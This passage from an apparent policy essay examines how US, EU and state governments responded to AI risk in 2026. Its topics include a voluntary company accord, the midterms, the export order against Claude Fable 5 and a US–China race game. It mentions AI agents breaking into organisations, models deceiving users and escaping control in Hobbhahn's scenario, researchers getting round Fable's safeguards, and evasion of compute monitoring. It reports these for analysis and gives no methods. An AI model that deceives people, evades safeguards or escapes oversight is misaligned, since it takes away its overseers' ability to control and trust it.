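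Congress did little more. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked for an immediate hearing with the companies' executives. The committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, had previously said there should be "rules and guardrails" but called slowing AI an "impossible endeavor". On 15 September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation was unlikely before major incidents occurred. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had evidently not been major enough to prompt such legislation.

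Those events suggest that telling leaders their lives are in danger isn't always enough to make them act. Trump had heard the warning from the heads of three leading AI companies and didn't believe it. People with so much money at stake may be poor messengers, since listeners can suspect them of advertising their products or protecting themselves from lawsuits. But much the same warnings convinced Sanders without a catastrophe, and he introduced his bill to ban superintelligence later that month.

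The White House then acted, though not by making law. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. In early October, Trump announced a government "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026).

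The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it planned to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is close to what happened in the July attack. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

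So the incidents influenced policy, at least in its wording. But the standards will arrive more than six months after the attack, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The accord is not a strong policy response. It could become the basis for one if the government gave it legal force, but audits and controls would still slow dangerous development only if somebody had the power to stop a model that failed an audit.

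### The midterm elections and data centres

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres during the general election, nearly all of them negative.

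The exit poll may not show the public alarm that supporters of a halt have been waiting for, because it asked about AI and data centres together, and many people oppose data centres for reasons unrelated to what happens inside them. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) describes worries about electricity, water and household costs. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, connects a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd congressional district to anger over noise and pollution. A voter with those complaints might be happy for companies to train the same models somewhere else.

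*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) discusses an August survey of 1,000 American adults. In the survey, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans. When asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life.

Local votes were even more one-sided, with voters approving limits in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November. The measures ranged from an outright ban on data centres in Ohio to a 180-day moratorium in Maine, but the count also includes a ban in Emporia, Kansas, on certain battery storage systems. Sanders later gave a figure of 46 of 47 communities. Neither count measures support for limits on AI itself.

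The same caution applies to the winners' platforms. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa wants a moratorium on new projects, an end to tax breaks for the industry and a requirement that developers pay their full electricity costs. A rich company could meet the last two demands by spending more money. If enough companies did, some of the opposition might fade without any change in how they develop AI.

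Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five areas. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. A change of party control may therefore matter less for AI safety than for data centres, though it does change who runs the committees and decides which bills get a vote. The close scores also suggest that a safety law could attract support from both parties.

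Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI boosters, and it argues that boosters were the most likely to lose. But the figure supports that argument only if boosters were less common among Republicans who kept their seats, and Newsweek does not make that comparison.

Some other evidence suggests support for regulating AI. In his December speech, Sanders cited a poll in which 81% said Congress was not doing enough to regulate it. International Business Times reports that campaign groups focused on AI safety did well, while Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support pro-AI candidates, lost the only competitive race it entered. These results are more relevant, though "regulate AI" could mean protecting children or jobs, and few voters probably had a compute limit in mind.

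Opposition to data centres could still slow AI unintentionally. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the data centre capacity planned in the United States. Companies with less new computing capacity would have to choose between training larger models and serving their customers. But the moratoria would leave existing data centres running, and a company could give its most dangerous project priority in using them. The moratoria would also apply to data centres for streaming films much as they would to those for training frontier models.

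### After the election

Trump's language softened again. Asked on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said they were manageable and that "I don't mind guardrails", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He was open to working with Democrats on safeguards but did not want to fall into "a deep second position" behind China. He had said nearly the same thing on 13 September, the day before he wrote about a conspiracy, so the remark is weak evidence that the election changed his mind, and it does little to show what he would sign.

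The companies' requests became more specific. On 30 November, Amodei published the outline for a law, described earlier, and hours later Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The Business Times reported that the election and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. In 2023, the workshop's participants had estimated a roughly 25% chance that Altman would publicly oppose an AI race by 2025. His statement came close to that, about a year after their deadline.

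Two days later, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* quotes his demand for "immediate and bold action" by Congress and his remark that "I would rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce his bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

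The speech also shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI caused an incident. Sanders listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and an outage of several days in a classified National Security Agency communications system. He said such incidents could be the start of "catastrophic breakdowns" in critical infrastructure. He also quoted the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. The attacks Burnham described involved AI, but its role in the disruptions Sanders listed is unproven. If investigators later trace those to ordinary faults, opponents will find it easier to dismiss the next warning too.

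Press reports can exaggerate in the same way. Anthropic had only postponed one training run, but Common Dreams wrote that the company was halting development of its most advanced models because it feared humans could lose control of them.

### What five months can tell us

A pessimist can point out that 2026 was a fairly good test of whether warnings make governments act, and that the US government mostly failed it. AI agents broke into real organisations, the companies that made them admitted it, and the heads of leading companies asked to be restrained. By early December there was a voluntary accord, a new government body and some deadlines, but no binding federal limit on dangerous AI development. 2026 may already have brought a moderate catastrophe under the workshop's loose definition, since Burnham, a head of government, spoke publicly about a rise in attacks. The workshop's participants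 thought that compute limits would probably not follow even a moderate catastrophe.

An optimist can reply that the debate moved a long way in those months. Congress had no bill to ban superintelligence in July but had one by the end of September. The president called the danger a hoax in mid-September and signed an accord about it two weeks later. By November the heads of two leading AI companies were asking for legal or technical limits on what they could build. The Congress elected that month will not sit until January 2027, so it has had no chance to respond.

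The lack of a law so far is weak evidence about whether the government responds to warnings. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it responds strongly. Even a responsive government might have an 85% chance of passing no binding limit within five months, while an unresponsive one might have a 99% chance. Seeing no law should then lower the 50% only to about 46%. Continued inaction through the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence. If a responsive government had only a 30% chance of having done nothing by then, and an unresponsive one 95%, inaction would lower the original 50% to 24%. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible ones give the same pattern, because even a responsive government can take longer than five months to act. Congress took 11 months to pass its education law after Sputnik.

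Trump's statements are stronger evidence than the lack of a law, and they support the pessimist's view. He has consistently objected that limits would help China, and a warning incident at an American company does not answer that objection. An incident in China, or one that plainly threatened both countries, might do more.

Trump can also veto bills from the new Congress. Aronoff put the Democrats at 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats on 6 November, with the count unfinished. On those numbers, they would need six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so any federal limit on AI before January 2029 would need Trump's consent unless 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives voted against him. International Business Times reports that the Democrats are likely to start by investigating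 the industry and that major legislation may take time.

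## Can governments carry out a strong response well?

A law that Congress and the president approve still has to work. Officials must choose a measure that restrains dangerous AI, then enforce it against companies with strong reasons to look for loopholes. These are the third and fourth of the six steps. Political scientists call a government's ability to carry out its decisions state capacity, and some people who accept that AI is dangerous doubt that governments have enough of it.

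### Why willing governments fail

A regulator needs staff who can judge a frontier model, and many people with that skill work for the AI companies. The job is also getting harder, so a team that is good enough this year may not be next year. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, says more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to tell why they act as they do.

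Companies can lend the missing expertise. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised US government testers early access to important new models, help from its technical staff and a large allocation of computing power. Officials could then run tests they might not manage alone, but they would depend on the company for the model, the machines and some of the expertise. Such dependence is one route to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because officials who learn most of what they know about a technology from its makers may come to share the makers' view of it.

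Lobbying is more direct. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If each chip matched an H100 running at half speed, Tencent's 150,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's upper limit, in under four hours.

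Commerce agents also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, for suspected chip smuggling. According to the New York Times, the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the order of events doesn't prove that the lawyers caused the transfer. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

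The industry often loses, too. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a trade group had asked him to veto it. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that lobbyists may do better in quiet licensing decisions than in public votes. A strong response would involve many licensing decisions.

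Congress is also slow. By early December its members had not agreed on the core of a federal law or on whether it should override state laws. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. They also put the Democrats at 56 Senate seats, so a bill would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, not the six implied by the unfinished count.

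A bad law can itself cause delay. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator who objected to a federal proposal to restrict state rules for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." If efficiency triples each year, developers could reach today's abilities with a twenty-seventh of the compute by the end of that period.

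Even a law that passes quickly can define its targets badly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold spares small companies and is easy to apply, but DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B used 20 to 25 times fewer operations than that. A developer who matched the most capable models with a more efficient method could fall outside the law.

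### Catastrophe through chaos

Officials may have to make all these choices under pressure. Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes how that could end in disaster without anyone behaving stupidly. Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, imagines a period of six months to three years between AI that can transform the economy and superintelligence. In this scenario, at least three companies are within six months of one another. Their systems are aligned well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to align the next ones reliably.

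Everyone then has an understandable reason to carry on. Customers keep using systems that sometimes deceive them, because the benefits exceed the harm. Companies fear that a rival will get ahead if they stop. Military leaders know that a superintelligence might escape control, but they worry more about another country building it first, and they rely on the companies to explain new developments. Politicians like the economic growth and treat AI as one more technology. Nobody has decided when the military should take over or written a last-resort plan that would let the president break the deadlock.

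In this story, the risks of war, misuse, a seizure of power by a company or a country, and AI systems taking control all grow at once. Hobbhahn cannot say which would happen first. Afterwards, each survivor could blame somebody else, for example by saying the military would not have let them stop.

If there were five such dangers, independent of one another and each with a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41%. A policy that removed one danger would lower that only to 34%, while a policy that halved the chance of each would lower it to 23%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a narrow law may lower the total risk only a little even if it works. If Hobbhahn is right, governments have more to gain from slowing the whole process than from perfecting a defence against any one danger.

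His predictions about government have been fairly accurate so far. He expected no major US law on frontier safety and a heavy reliance on voluntary efforts, and he has been right about both. But he thought it extremely unlikely that any company would pause voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training, though only for weeks. He also expected that most voters would not treat AI as a core issue, at least at first, which looks less certain after the midterms. He considers the scenario the most typical kind of catastrophe, though not the most likely future, and finds it unsatisfying because it gives so little guidance on what to fix.

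### Ozone, nuclear weapons and COVID-19

Governments have faced large technical dangers before, and they did best when few people had to change what they were doing.

| Case | Who bore the cost | Who had to comply | How officials checked | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | Chemical companies and their customers, with rich countries helping poorer ones pay | A small number of producers, and the industries that used their chemicals | National reports and trade controls, backed by scientists' air measurements | Countries phased out nearly 99% of the controlled chemicals |
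| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Mainly states that gave up the option of a bomb | Nearly every state, though far fewer could have built one | International inspectors, mostly at declared sites | Nine states have nuclear weapons |
| Response to COVID-19 (from 2020) | Almost everyone | Billions of people | Police and border checks, but mostly people's own willingness | About 14.9 million excess deaths in two years, but vaccines in under a year |

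The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs and similar ozone-destroying chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. The *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by a UN-backed panel, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, long resisted limits but accepted them in 1986. It could expect to profit from substitutes.

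Some producers cheated. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had risen by about a quarter after 2012. Later research traced roughly half the rise to eastern China, and emissions had fallen again by 2019. The cheating could be detected because CFC-11 collects in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A secret training run leaves no such trace. AI companies also have no substitute to sell that would earn them as much as superintelligence might.

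The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them now. The treaty probably achieved less than that gap suggests, since Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a forecast, and American promises of protection also gave allies less reason to build bombs. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while a member of the treaty, and inspectors discovered its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

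The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had the bomb keep it in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. An AI halt would be much harder because it would first restrain those leading AI development. Companies also sell the AI models that worry governments, whereas nuclear weapons have no consumer market.

COVID-19 is the best evidence for the pessimists. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered heavy losses. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent laboratories a faulty test, and federal rules kept many of them from using their own until the end of the month. The World Health Organization estimates that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

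But governments also spent enormous sums and helped companies produce vaccines within a year. Watson and colleagues estimate in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (2022) that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year. Governments proved better at paying for a solution than at controlling what billions of people did. A limit on AI would require far fewer people to comply. But during the pandemic officials could watch the death figures and correct their mistakes, whereas people who lost control of a superintelligence might get no second attempt.

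### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how fast it could move against a single AI company. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners who defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the company received an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such a rule cannot work for a cloud service, because users can disguise their location and an American can forward a model's answers to a foreigner.

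The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the technique as narrow and the software flaws it exposed as minor. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, giving the government's side, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

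Anthropic later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If so, the government had withdrawn one product while leaving others with the same ability on sale. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had an interest in the result, so they aren't conclusive. Some observers suspected the government of acting on a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February and the two were still in court over it.

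The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce had previously used such letters mainly to restrict chip exports. For this letter, it cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military intelligence uses by certain countries, including China and Russia. But the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter didn't identify any military intelligence use.

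Commerce also had to treat access to a model as an export. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable a question never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department had also previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies extract the technology indirectly by training their own models on an American model's answers. Harvard Law Review calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". A company affected by the order sued on 23 June.

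Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity.

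The episode shows that the state has power over AI companies but can use it bluntly. Officials got Anthropic, a leading company, to withdraw its best models within hours, without a new law or a court order, and they won concessions on future releases. But they acted three days after release, over a disputed technical claim, and imposed a nationality rule that nobody could apply. They also restricted only two finished models and left Anthropic free to train the next one.

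The case is also little evidence of what would happen if a company resisted. Anthropic complied at once, and could do so because it kept the model on servers it controlled. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, points out that governments cannot shut off open models in this way, because anyone can download the weights and users can remove the safeguards. He adds that customers, especially in Europe, learned from the order not to rely on American models for anything essential. The most capable open alternatives at the time were Chinese, so a blunt order may push users towards models the US government cannot recall.

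Kahn describes the result as a licensing system that officials deny having and whose rules they seem to invent as they go. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Altman saying he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argues that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through one-off private orders like this one. A statute could give officials the same power with a public test and a right of appeal. Amodei had asked for roughly that a few days before the letter arrived.

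### Law in Europe and the American states

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before it gained these powers.

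The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission has no overall picture of incidents and has learned of some from the press, although the companies do report incidents as the law requires. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If that is true,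 even a company that hides nothing cannot tell the regulator everything the regulator needs to know.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

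Meanwhile the EU has postponed other parts of the Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months late. Rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys will apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. The official reasons are that technical standards weren't ready and that member states were slow to set up national authorities.

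The postponement is better evidence about governments' capacity to carry out rules than about their handling of catastrophic risks. The delayed rules cover products such as recruitment tools, which few people expect to cause a catastrophe, and the powers over general-purpose models took effect on time. But if governments with years of notice could not appoint the authorities for fairly ordinary rules, they might struggle to staff an agency that has to judge whether a superintelligence is safe. The EU also cannot stop a company from training a model in California, though it can keep that model out of Europe.

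American states have gone ahead without Congress, though with much weaker penalties than the EU's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version lawmakers passed in 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry opposition and negotiations with the governor, these fell to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue, while the EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue would allow a fine of $1.5 billion.

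Other state laws have little to do with catastrophe. An Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers. The state laws that do address dangerous models may not last, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would originally have blocked states from adding requirements for audits and incident reports, but its Democratic co-author now wants stricter state laws to survive.

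None of these European or state rules yet amounts to a strong policy response. The Commission's powers come closest, because it could use them to keep a dangerous model off a large market.

### The case for a crude limit

Supporters of a halt can reply that most of these failures come from trying to be precise. A regulator needs experts, honest information from the company and a good definition to decide whether a particular model is safe, but to forbid large training runs it mainly needs to know who has the chips and what they are doing with them. Very few companies train frontier models, one company designs most of the chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips.

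Governments could also impose a crude limit first and pass a better law later. Phil Aroneanu, who runs Irreplaceable, a group campaigning to halt all frontier AI development, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. This approach would suit the situation Hobbhahn describes, in which officials have no time to work out which danger matters most.

How easily a government could enforce such a limit depends on how high it is. The table shows how many chips it would take to reach each limit in 90 days, assuming, as before, that an H100 runs at half speed and costs about $31,000.

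| Limit on training compute | Chips needed | Cost of the chips | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | about 26,000 | $800 million | 18 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 2,600 | $80 million | 1.8 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | about 260 | $8 million | 0.18 megawatts |

The reply is strong if the limit is 10²⁶ operations, because few organisations can spend $800 million on chips and their data centres are hard to hide. But at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, an ordinary company or university could own enough hardware to break the law. Officials would then have to trace chips through dealers and cloud services, and the Megaspeed case suggests they are not yet good at that.

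With only a few companies to regulate, inspectors have fewer places to visit, but the losses fall on a few very rich firms, each with a strong reason to fight the limit. A simple numerical limit leaves them less room to argue over how the rule applies to them. They would probably try to raise the limit or win exemptions, as Nvidia did when it obtained permission to sell chips to China.

Any fixed limit on computation becomes less effective over time, so a government that started with a limit of 10²⁶ operations might have to lower it to 10²⁴ in about four years. By then, it would need to have built an agency that could find a few hundred chips instead of tens of thousands.

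## Could rival states be held to the same limits?

A government can enforce limits only on developers within its reach. To avert a catastrophe, it would also have to hold rival states to the same limits, which is the fifth of the six steps. At present, that mostly means the United States and China holding each other to them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a US pause alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

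Estimates from 2026 suggest a similar lag. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that the gap is now shrinking, and reports that American models' share of the traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year. But that share reflects popularity, and some Chinese models are far cheaper, so they could win customers while remaining months behind. The gap looks wider in chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China is "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, though he was defending American chip policy at the time.

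A pause might gain slightly more time than the lag suggests, because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a company behind the frontier can train its model on the answers of a leader's model, or a state can steal the leader's model. A Chinese company that caught up would lose those shortcuts. Even so, if safety work halves a 20% risk every two years, six months lowers it only to about 17%, and the United States would have given up its lead for that reduction.

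Companies face the same pressure. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If every company adopted that condition, none would pause in a close race. Anthropic did delay a training run later in the year, and it asked for a law that would also restrain its rivals. Companies can ask their government for such a law, but no higher authority governs the United States and China, so both would have to find any limit worth keeping.

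### A game between two states

A simple game shows when that could happen. Two states each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Racing by either state also creates a chance p of a catastrophe in which each state loses L, an average loss of p × L each. In the table, L is 10, about three times what each state gets when both slow down.

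| Outcome for one state | No risk (p = 0) | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| It slows alone | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A state that races while its rival slows gets 4 − 10p instead of 3, so it gains by racing only if p is below 10%. Below that level, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties' separate interests lead them to a result that neither wants.

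Above 10%, a state that expects its rival to slow has no reason to race, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because once the rival is racing the danger exists anyway, and a state that joins in gets one unit more than a state that holds back. Two governments could therefore end up racing even if both believed that racing was very dangerous.

Whether each state slows down depends on how much it trusts the other to do the same. If a state thinks its rival will slow with probability q, it should slow too when q is greater than 1/(pL), where p is the risk of catastrophe. At an 11% risk, it needs to be about 91% confident that its rival will slow. At a 20% risk it needs to be more than 50% confident, and at a 50% risk, more than 20%. A greater danger therefore makes agreement easier, provided both governments believe in it.

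A treaty can also work below the 10% threshold if it includes a penalty for cheating. At p = 5%, a state that secretly races gets 3.5 instead of 3, a gain of 0.5. If detection brings a sanction worth 2, the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of detection is above 25%. The other state could impose that sanction without a court by racing too, which would cut the cheat's payoff from 3.5 to 1.5, a loss of 2. The threat is believable because a state that discovers its rival racing does better by joining in.

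For a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax, p is zero and cheating brings a gain of 1, so the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% to deter it. The threat also fails if a state can win before its cheating is detected. With fast recursive self-improvement, a few months of secret work might produce a lead that the other state could never close.

The game's numbers are all invented, and it assumes that both states have the same payoffs and agree on the risk. If American leaders put the risk at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, China would race, and the United States would expect that and race too. The game also leaves out every other country and treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, when companies, armies and political factions within a state want different things and can change course over years.

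The result depends heavily on two of the game's assumptions. One is that the loss from a catastrophe is about three times the benefit of cooperating, but the loss would surely be greater if everyone died. If L were 100, racing against a restrained rival would be worthwhile only when p was below 1%. The other assumption is that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

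### Is the race worth winning?

The value of 4 for racing alone assumes that the winner gets something worth having. Supporters of a race usually say the winner will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this at first but still reject racing. They argue that a hurried race increases the chance that AI systems take over, that whoever controls them seizes power, and that a losing state starts a war to prevent defeat. It also leaves societies less time to adapt, so smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over decisions to AI until they no longer control what happens.

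They then question whether the state that won the race would keep its advantage. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would keep out the best-equipped states. A rival could therefore catch up by stealing the leader's technology, or attack its data centres. If AI systems rapidly improved themselves, the leader might get too far ahead for theft to close the gap, but those systems would also be the most likely to escape their makers' control, and then no state would have the advantage.

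Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put this in their own payoff table. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 3 and its rival gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In their table, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a suspicious government would still race.

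Their case rests more on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. Racing persuades the other side that restraint is hopeless, so a prediction that China will race can be self-fulfilling. In 2025 they thought that neither country was in an all-out race, since governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries and anyone could download many leading models. Events over the next year make this harder to maintain, at least about attitudes in Washington. Bessent said in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

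### Checking that the other side has stopped

The game suggests that inspectors need a fair chance of catching a violation that a skilled state is trying to hide, but don't need to catch every one. The draft treaty would require a count of chips, followed by inspections of the data centres that hold them, as well as checks for forbidden research.

New chips are fairly easy to count because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. To count existing chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

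Inspectors could find nearly all of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a training run above the treaty's upper limit. Suppose the world has the equivalent of ten million H100s and inspectors find 99% of them. The missing 100,000, running at half speed for 90 days, could carry out a training run nearly 400 times the limit. If inspectors found 99.99%, the remaining 1,000 could still carry out one almost four times the limit.

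Export controls could make China's chips harder to count. Trump has said he would accept selling China no chips at all, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him worrying that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves". If China's supply chain included no American firms, foreign inspectors would have fewer records to compare with China's own figures.

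Inspectors at the data centres would have to tell whether chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later make these checks less intrusive, but engineers have yet to develop reliable ones. Software can also monitor signs such as the chips' power draw and memory use. This can reveal a large training run, but a permitted model might look much the same whether or not it was doing forbidden research. Detecting such research would require screening what the model reads and writes, and users might disguise their work much as they now trick models into ignoring their safeguards.

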